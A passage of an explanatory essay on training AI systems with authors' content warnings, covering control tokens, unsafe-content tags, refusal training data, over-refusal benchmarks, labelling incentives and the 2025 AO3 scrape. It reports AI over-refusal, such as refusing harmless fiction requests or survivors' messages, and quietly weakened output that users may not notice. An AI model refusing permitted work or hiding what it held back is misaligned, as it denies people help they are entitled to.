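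### Keeping the data and adding control tokens

A developer can instead keep every text and attach its label, so that the model learns what each label means and can produce text of either kind. Korbak and colleagues called their version conditional training:

1. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences.
2. A toxicity classifier scored each sentence.
3. They put a "good" marker before sentences on the acceptable side of a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
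4. They trained a model in the usual way to predict the markers and the text.
5. When generating text, they started with the "good" marker.

The conditional model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. The conditional model also kept more of its general ability for a given reduction in toxicity than models trained with the other methods tested, including filtering. The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output, so any mistakes it made would not show up in the result.

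This is the best of the four routes for author labels because the label keeps its original meaning. A marker for graphic violence would describe the text that follows it, just as the author's warning did. The developer could turn the marker on for an adult who wants a story about a siege and off for a child who wants a story about knights.

Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents, which is a problem for fan fiction because an AO3 warning covers a whole work. If every page of a violent novel carries the violence marker, even pages without violence, the model may learn that the marker means "the sort of novel that contains violence". Turning off the marker could then change the genre of the model's writing as well as remove the violence.

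### Who controls the label

Castillo and colleagues explain another weakness with a short formula. When a model doesn't receive a label *f*, it has to infer one from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, *f*) × P(*f* | text), summed over the possible labels

Suppose a story opens in a trench, and the model assigns an 80% probability that it is the kind of story that has a violence warning. If half of the stories with a warning and 5% of those without one turn graphic at this point, the probability of a graphic continuation is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. If the developer sets the label to "no warning" and the model relies on it fully, the probability falls to 0.05.

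Without a fixed label, whoever writes the text controls P(*f* | text), and a user can raise it with a few violent sentences. A marker in the same stream of text as the user's words gives only partial protection, because the model may still follow those words when they conflict with the marker.

Castillo and colleagues therefore built MANCELLE-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters and a separate channel for labels. The part of the model that writes text can read this channel but can't alter it. In their tests, it withstood hostile prompts that defeated comparable open models steered by prompts or by changes to their internal activity.

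The labels in MANCELLE-3B come from patterns in another model's internal activity, which the team grouped into 844 features. The team avoided a short hand-picked list because a developer who later wanted another label would have to repeat all of the training. Author labels have the same drawback: a developer who trained on the 36 fan fiction warnings could not later turn off eye contact without retraining, because the list omits it, although Mastodon users warn about it.

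### Tags for unsafe text

Maini and colleagues inserted a single tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at a random 5% of positions in passages with a high risk score. The model learned to predict the tag like any other word. It could then detect its own unsafe writing by estimating how likely the tag was to come next.

The SafeBeam search method uses this estimate. At each step, the model considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. After the maths training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model trained with tags, compared with 20.0% against a model trained with the team's other safety data but no tags. When the team introduced the tags only in the later fine-tuning stage, the rate was about 30%.

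Sam and colleagues also found that SafeBeam worked best when tags were present from the start of pretraining. A developer would therefore have to choose the labels before knowing what later policies will require.

If the tags were placed according to authors' violence warnings, SafeBeam would probably steer the model away from violent scenes whatever the user asked for. A user who asked for a siege would get a bland one, which is arguably worse than an open refusal because the user might not realise that the system had held anything back.

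Adding a field for warnings would be technically easy. Each training text for the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) already begins with a line giving its type, language, subject area and source. Such metadata can also speed up training, but only if it is detailed. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed metadata needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while broad categories made no noticeable difference. A yes/no sensitive flag would therefore probably not speed up training, though the results with "good" and "bad" markers suggest that it could still be useful for controlling the model.

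### Rating tags in image generators

The best evidence on labels that people set themselves comes from image generators. Danbooru's tags are set by its community, often not by the artist, so they are closer to readers' labels than to author labels.

In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained an image model largely on Danbooru pictures. Each caption lists the number of people, the characters' names, a rating, general tags, the artist, and some information about quality and date. Developers usually drop some tags at random during training so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. When Park and colleagues did this with provocative tags, the model sometimes produced provocative pictures that users had not asked for. They then kept those tags in every caption and found they could prevent such pictures by leaving the tags out of the prompt or steering the model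 away from them.

The explanation is probably that some explicit pictures lack the explicit tag. Suppose 1,000 pictures have captions that describe a woman on a beach, and 100 of them are explicit. If all 100 have the tag, none of the untagged pictures are explicit. If half of them lose it, 50 of the 950 untagged pictures are explicit, so a model that learns these proportions will produce an explicit picture for about one in 20 ordinary beach prompts.

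A forgotten warning affects a text model the same way a dropped tag affects an image model. A developer who used optional warnings as control tokens would first have to fill in many of the missing ones. Park and colleagues don't report how often unwanted pictures appeared before and after the change, so their account is a developer's observation rather than a measured effect.

*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial image model trained on about 6 million tagged pictures from crowd-sourced sites. The training method gave less weight to pictures whose tags were very common and could give more to those with rare tags. The same method might stop a fan fiction model from learning a great deal about pornography and almost nothing about animal cruelty, but it would also give more weight to rare tags applied by mistake.

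### Screening prompts and answers

A developer can leave the chatbot unchanged and train a separate classifier on author labels to block prompts or answers. The classifiers built from AO3 tags could in principle do this.

Author labels would work better on answers than on prompts, because a chatbot's story resembles the stories in the classifier's training data. A prompt such as "write the fall of the city and don't spare the details" doesn't mention blood or screaming, so a classifier that relies on those words would miss it. The same classifier might flag a survivor's message to a chatbot, which does contain them.

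The bigger problem is that the classifier could block fiction and accounts of abuse while missing requests for help with crimes. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 lead to violent fiction, 100 come from people describing abuse, and 20 ask for practical help with a crime. A classifier trained on warnings might flag 60% of the first two groups and 1% of the remaining requests. It would then block 300 requests for fiction, 60 from people describing abuse, and 94 others, and would probably miss all 20 of the crime requests.

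Users also can't reason with a separate classifier. *Door-in-the-Face* recorded blocks by providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, because nothing said in the conversation can change those blocks. A novelist can explain the plot to a chatbot, but the explanation doesn't help if the classifier has already blocked the answer.

A gentler use of the classifier would be to decide when to show a warning. The model could put a note above a violent chapter, or ask whether the user wants the graphic version. A false alarm would only make the user click once, and showing a warning would match what the authors' labels taught the classifier to predict.

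### Turning labelled works into conversations

The most direct way to train a model to refuse is to turn works into example conversations. Maini and colleagues did this with web pages that had a risk score of 4 or 5. They used a language model to rewrite each page as a conversation in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines. The refusals had to be respectful, explain what was wrong with the request, and offer an alternative when appropriate.

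Adding these refusal conversations lowered the attack success rate from 33.6% to 25.1%. Adding articles and stories about why harmful behaviour is wrong lowered it further, to 20.0%. The refusals made the bigger difference by the paper's figures, although the paper credits the articles with the largest gain.

The method depends on the score picking out text that corresponds to a bad request. If author warnings replaced the score, a fan fiction battle would become a training example in which the chatbot refuses to write a battle scene, and a survivor's post would become one in which it refuses a plea for help. The language model would write both refusals fluently, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

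Even with a risk score, the choice of categories reflects a policy about what to refuse. The harmful requests in these conversations include sexual or adult content, so a model trained on them might refuse erotica that another developer allows for adults.

The model may also learn to refuse requests because they contain certain words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 256 harmful requests, each containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". There are five training sets, one for each word. In each set, only the answers to requests with that word, about 51 of the 256, include a refusal statement, and the other answers just explain the problem. The test then uses 250 harmless requests that contain the words. Author labels would increase this risk, because "blood", "dead" and "kill" were among the strongest signs of a violence warning in the AO3 experiments.

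Labelled stories could be more useful as a source of requests that the chatbot should answer. If their authors permit it, a developer could turn violent stories into requests for fiction, each paired with a good chapter, and accounts of abuse into requests paired with a supportive reply. The harmful requests would come from another source, such as text that annotators had judged against a harm taxonomy. Violent words would then appear in both groups, so the model would have to learn to recognize what the user is trying to do.

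### Measuring over-refusal

The safety pretraining studies found little over-refusal. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests about controversial or harmful-sounding subjects and found no apparent loss of helpfulness, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest one. Sam and colleagues used everyday requests and found that models complied slightly more often when safety data was added early in pretraining. With SafeBeam, early tagging made refusals slightly more common, but more of the remaining answers were helpful. In both studies the labels came from models used to identify harm, so the results are weak evidence that labels authors apply for other reasons would also cause little over-refusal.

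The *Door-in-the-Face* study collected 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless ones from over-refusal benchmarks, and gave each prompt once to six models. It found that current text models do so well on the classic over-refusal sets that little room for improvement remains.

Models that take spoken requests refuse harmless ones much more often. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models with requests that sound harmful but aren't, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.40%. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell for every model. Some of these refusals evidently happened because the models didn't use the context properly, and a content label contains even less context than a recording.

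The figures from different tests aren't directly comparable. Maini and colleagues counted partial refusals as over-refusal, while the *Door-in-the-Face* study counted a refusal only if two judges from different model families agreed.

A direct experiment on author labels would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same requests, changing only whether they use the author's warnings or a written policy to choose which requests get refusals. They could then test both copies on requests for violent fiction, help after abuse and practical help with crimes. About 600 requests of each kind would usually be enough to tell a refusal rate of 5% from one of 2%.

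## Incentives and consent when labels are reused

An experiment like that could use warnings that authors wrote only for their readers. Once a platform uses warnings to decide how many people see a post, or whether it earns money, some authors will change what they mark. An author who leaves off a label to protect their income does so deliberately, unlike one who forgets it, and may label differently when the platform's rules change.

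### When labelling pays

Suppose that labelling a violent video costs its author 500 views, because the platform recommends labelled videos less often. If the platform catches an unlabelled one, the author loses 3,000 views. An author who cares only about views will label the video when

chance of detection × 3,000 > 500

The author labels the video only when the chance of detection is above about 17%. At 10%, the expected penalty for leaving it unlabeled is 300 views, which is too small to change the author's choice. At 20%, the penalty rises to 600 views, which is enough.

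Authors decide whether to label a post based on what they believe the label will do. Some of the social media users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed feared that a warning would reduce their reach, and that fear can discourage labelling even on a platform that doesn't reduce the reach of labelled posts. Bluesky says it doesn't demote posts for carrying an author's label, which should reduce that fear if users believe it. Authors also act on conscience. AO3's volunteers don't enforce the free-text tags, but authors still add warnings there in huge numbers.

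The same calculation also leads authors to add unnecessary labels. If the author of a history video that follows the rules but includes battlefield footage sees a 20% chance that a moderator will wrongly treat it as unlabelled violence, labelling it again loses fewer views on average. Doubling the penalty to 6,000 views makes the label worthwhile at any risk above about 8%. Higher penalties therefore lead authors to add more of the missing labels but also more unnecessary ones, and a classifier trained on these labels may learn to treat history documentaries as violent content.

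Some authors can also disguise the content. On TikTok, people write "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid moderation. Suppose this loses the author 100 views and cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 5%. The expected loss is 100 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 250 views, compared with 500 for labelling and 600 for doing nothing. The video then enters the training data without a label or the words that would have revealed its content.

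Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of behaviour in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, a developer publishes a classifier, and people then spend effort or money to change the features it measures. The developer does better by anticipating those changes when choosing the classifier.

### How a classifier changes its own training data

The chance of detection depends on the classifier, which in turn depends on the labels authors supplied earlier.

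Suppose that labelling a violent video loses its author between 0 and 1,000 views, spread evenly across authors. If an unlabelled video has a 10% chance of being detected and the penalty is 3,000 views, the expected penalty is 300 views, so the 30% of authors who would lose less than that by labelling will label. Suppose also that more correct labels make a better classifier, so that the chance of detection is 5% plus a fifth of the share of violent videos that were labelled in the last training set.

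If authors label 25% of violent videos at the start, the first classifier catches 10% of the unlabelled ones. Authors respond by labelling 30%. The next classifier catches 11%, which raises labelling to 33%. The changes shrink with each round, and labelling settles at 37.5%, with the classifier catching 12.5% of unlabelled violent videos.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such an endpoint performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. They also show that a stable model need not be the best one available. In the example, 62.5% of violent videos still have no label at the stable point, and further retraining won't change that share.

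The outcome is very sensitive to the penalty:

| Penalty for a missing label | Share of violent videos with labels at the stable point | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 views | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 3,500 views | 58% | 17% |
| 4,000 views | 100% | 25% |

This undermines the corrections for missing labels, which rely on an estimate of how often authors mark violent content. If a developer measured a rate of 25% before launch and the rate later rose to 37.5%, continuing to divide by 0.25 would overstate the probability of violence by half.

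The feedback can also make a classifier worse at detecting whatever it already misses. In the earlier example, all authors lose 500 views by labelling. If the classifier catches 20% of unlabelled fights but only 10% of unlabelled animal cruelty, authors label the fights but not the cruelty, so every video of animal cruelty counts as harmless in the next training set.

Random checks by people would break this loop, because a video's chance of being checked wouldn't depend on earlier labels. Checking 17% of all videos would be far too expensive, but a platform could check 2% and raise the penalty to 30,000 views, for an expected penalty of 600 views. An author with a harmless video and a 2% risk of a moderator's mistake would then have the same reason to label it.

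### Schemes in which makers rate their own work

Several industries already ask the people who make or sell something to rate it themselves.

| Scheme | Who checks the ratings | What a wrong rating can cost | Published error figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's Self-Certification for advertising | YouTube's software and human reviewers | Slower approval, or a review of the channel's right to earn ad income | Creators see their own record, but YouTube's help pages give no overall rate |
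| YouTube's "made for kids" setting | YouTube's software and US regulators | Legal penalties | No overall rate known |
| Age-rating questionnaire for games, in Australia | The government's Classification Board | Loss of the rating | Yearly counts of checks and revocations |
| Parental Advisory label on music | No outside auditor | No fixed penalty | No overall rate known |

YouTube's Self-Certification comes closest to a system for producing training labels. Tubefilter (2019) reported that YouTube had launched it with a limited group of creators, and YouTube's chief executive at the time said it should reduce the number of videos that wrongly lost their advertising. Creators now fill in a questionnaire about the content of each new video they want to earn money from. YouTube compares the answers with its own decisions and can usually judge a creator's accuracy after 20 videos.

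According to YouTube's *Uploading videos to monetize with ads*, the company uses the ratings of creators with a good record for its initial decision, so their ads can run as soon as a video is published. YouTube finds most discrepancies within an hour. New creators and those with a poor record must wait for the software to finish its checks before they earn anything. Repeated, egregious errors can lead YouTube to review whether a channel may stay in its Partner Program, through which creators earn ad income.

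An accuracy score based on 20 videos is rough. If a creator and YouTube agree on 18 of them, their long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A creator who always ticks "None of the above" can also score high if few of their videos deserve restricted advertising. This is also a problem for training, because YouTube uses creators' answers to improve its systems for everyone.

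"Accuracy" in this scheme means agreement with YouTube. Unless a creator asks for a human review, the decision may come from software, which YouTube admits is sometimes wrong. Creators who want quick approval therefore have a reason to learn to predict the software's decisions. If the software also learns from their ratings, creators and the software could agree more often without getting any closer to the written guidelines. Human reviewers can correct this drift only in the videos they review.

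The scheme may also encourage some creators to rate their videos too harshly. YouTube speeds up human review for people who rate a video as unsuitable for ads and ask for a reviewer. A creator who is unsure, or who distrusts the software, could choose the harsher rating to get a human review sooner. A researcher who took that rating for the creator's sincere opinion would be wrong.

The "made for kids" setting describes a video's audience, not its harmfulness, but it carries much larger penalties. Since January 2020, YouTube has required creators to declare whether their videos are for children, following a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over children's data. The setting turns off comments and personalised advertising, so creators who honestly mark a video as made for kids usually lose income. YouTube's software can overrule a creator's declaration. In September 2025, Disney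 agreed to pay $10 million to settle the commission's allegations that it had failed to mark some of its videos as made for kids.

Few creators will face a regulator, but a small creator could hardly survive a penalty of that size. Someone who makes cartoons for adults might therefore mark them as made for kids and accept the lower income. A classifier trained on these declarations would learn from both Disney's omissions and the small creator's excessive caution.

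Makers of mobile and online games can fill in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), whose software turns the answers into an age rating. Australia tested the tool before adopting it, and the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016) reviewed the trial. Australia's Classification Board now reports each year how many decisions by rating tools it checked and how many it revoked. These reports cover the IARC questionnaire and tools used by Netflix, Amazon and the classification company Spherex.

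Dividing revocations by checks gives the true error rate only if the Board chooses which ratings to check at random. Suppose 5% of 10,000 ratings are wrong, and the Board checks 200 games that parents complained about. It might revoke 60 of those ratings, or 30%, six times the true rate. The checks are still valuable for training because each pairs a maker's answer with an official's ruling on the same game, and most datasets of author labels have no such pairs.

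The music industry's Parental Advisory label has the weakest oversight of the four. The Recording Industry Association of America publishes guidelines for it, but record companies and artists decide which recordings get it. The label can reduce sales. Walmart refused for years to stock albums that carried it, and record companies released edited versions for such shops. A researcher who looks up lyrics by song title to train a classifier may therefore pair the original lyrics with the edited version's clean label.

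### The 2025 copy of AO3

People who fill in YouTube's questionnaire at least know that YouTube will use their answers. Authors on AO3 write warnings for readers, and most could not have expected the warnings to become training data.

In April 2025, AO3 users discovered that someone had copied most of the archive and posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* listed about 12.6 million public works with their full text, authors' usernames, ratings and warnings. The uploader, nyuuzyou, advertised the warnings and the "author-created folksonomy" (the tagging system authors had built themselves) in the announcement, *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*.

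The fullest account of what followed is *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in the fan-run wiki Fanlore that, as its title shows, opposes the uploader. It covers copies of seven websites, including AO3. By 23 April, all the datasets had been deleted or disabled because of copyright takedown notices. The uploader then put copies on ModelScope, a Chinese platform that removed them within hours, and on a personal website based in Russia, where they stayed online. The uploader also filed a formal objection to the takedowns.

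Hugging Face's page for the dataset still shows that it was disabled because of a takedown notice, and lists 2,244 downloads in a month. The page doesn't name the sender of the notice. One defender of the dataset argued that the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the non-profit that runs AO3, had no right to send notices because it doesn't own the stories. That suggests the OTW had sent at least one. The same person thought that individual authors could send notices, but that the dataset was fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

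Another defender argued, more practically, that takedowns hurt people who publish their datasets openly, while large AI companies can use similar data without telling anyone. This argument has some merit, since authors can object only to copies they know about. But it's a reason to make the companies disclose their data, and it doesn't give anyone else the author's permission.

### Opting out and opting in

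The OTW had set out its position two years earlier, in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* (2023). It explained that AO3 limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for abusive collection. In December 2022, the OTW asked Common Crawl, whose copies of the web many AI developers use, to stop collecting from AO3. It makes no technical exceptions for researchers, but it has no policy against "responsible data collection", which includes academic work. It has told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of AI training.

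Several people who replied to the statement wanted more than an opt-out. One argued that an opt-out leaves the work of preventing exploitation to the writers, some of whom don't know about the copying or have died, and asked for training only on works whose authors had opted in. An opt-in rule might still provide enough data for research on warnings, despite the usual objection that too few people would opt in. If writers gave permission for just 5% of the 12.6 million copied works, researchers would have 630,000 works, about twice as many as the PAN contest offered for training. Writers who opt in might tag differently from those who don't, so researchers would need permission to check a sample of other works.

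Events in late 2026 showed how weak an opt-out can be. AO3 shut down on 29 October after a security incident and returned with limited features on 15 November (ABC News, *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*, 2026). During the shutdown, a site called ao3.life republished thousands of stories and sold AI-generated audiobooks of them. The owner received more than 2,000 takedown requests in a day and closed the site (Cole, *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*, 2026). To prove that a story was theirs, authors were supposed to put a note on their AO3 profile, which they couldn't reach.

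Locking a story so that only logged-in users can read it, as the OTW recommends, didn't always help either. One author said on Bluesky that all of their locked works were on the copycat site. In *An apology from Ganesh*, the site's owner said that many works came from shared online folders and the older ones from an "arcane dataset from years ago". Ganesh didn't name the dataset, so there's no evidence that it was the 2025 copy. Either way, locking a story doesn't remove it from existing copies.

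Minkel (2026) reported in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* that some authors were planning to delete their works by the time the early anger had faded. This affects later datasets as well as readers. If the authors who leave are the ones who tag most carefully, the remaining public works will have poorer labels. Nobody seems to have measured whether careful taggers are more likely to leave, but researchers who rely on the archive have a selfish reason to care about consent.

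### Platform terms on training

X changed its terms in November 2024 to allow AI training on users' posts, then in June 2025 barred outside developers from using X content to train foundation models. X can therefore use the sensitivity marks that users set on their posts in ways that independent researchers often can't.

Mastodon's main server, mastodon.social, banned scraping for AI training in terms that took effect in July 2025. Those terms apply only to that server, but other servers receive copies of its posts, including the content warnings, and each has its own rules or none.

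Bluesky stated in November 2024 that it doesn't train generative AI on its users' posts and doesn't intend to. That statement doesn't bind other people who copy the posts. The network is public by design, and Bluesky explains that anyone can run a relay to get a full copy of it. An author's self-label is part of the post, so every copy includes it.

None of these terms distinguishes a post from its label. An author might be happy for a model to learn from their travel writing but not want their warning about a sexual assault to help decide which descriptions of assault a filter hides.

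### The case for reuse

Objections to reuse have to be weighed against the harm to people who would otherwise label the material. When Wiegmann and colleagues released their fan fiction data in 2023, they pointed to reports that OpenAI had outsourced the moderation of ChatGPT's output to workers in Kenya, and that social media companies had similarly used workers in the Philippines. These workers read or watch extreme material all day. Authors who add warnings have already read the material because they wrote it. If their labels could train a filter that works on other text, fewer people would need to look at the most extreme material.

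Authors' warnings are a reasonable guide to pornography but a poor one to harassment, so classifiers trained on them would spare moderators some categories of material but not others. Wiegmann and colleagues also insist that such technology wouldn't free companies from their duty to look after the workers they still employ.

The team acknowledges that its use of the data was "only partially compliant with its intended use", since authors meant the tags as warnings and the stories as something to read. It seems fair to require more permission the further a new use departs from that purpose. A browser tool that adds missing warnings helps readers in the way the authors intended. Many authors would never have agreed to a chatbot that refuses to write about abuse, or to an image generator that uses explicit tags to make more explicit pictures.

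Wiegmann and colleagues also published the works' ID numbers and a program for downloading the text from AO3, but kept the text itself in their own archive. They withheld it because authors might have removed works since the team collected them, some stories might be illegal in some countries, some describe real people, and the collection was large enough to train a model to generate distressing material.

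Under this arrangement, the next research group can't collect a story that its author has deleted, and a locked story is much harder to collect. Authors had no such control over the 2025 copy, because anyone who had downloaded it had the full text.

Releasing only IDs makes research slower and harder to repeat. Downloading all 1,092,322 works at one every five seconds would take 63 days. Two groups that did this a year apart would get different collections, and some authors would have edited their stories or warnings in between. A small difference between two models' scores could then come from the data rather than the models.

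The IDs don't make authors anonymous either. As long as a story is online, its ID leads to a page with the author's username, much as the web addresses in the removed Mastodon dataset identified people there. Deleting a story has no effect on a model already trained on it. To honour a later withdrawal fully, the developer would have to retrain the model without that author's work, though it could at least leave the work out of the next version.
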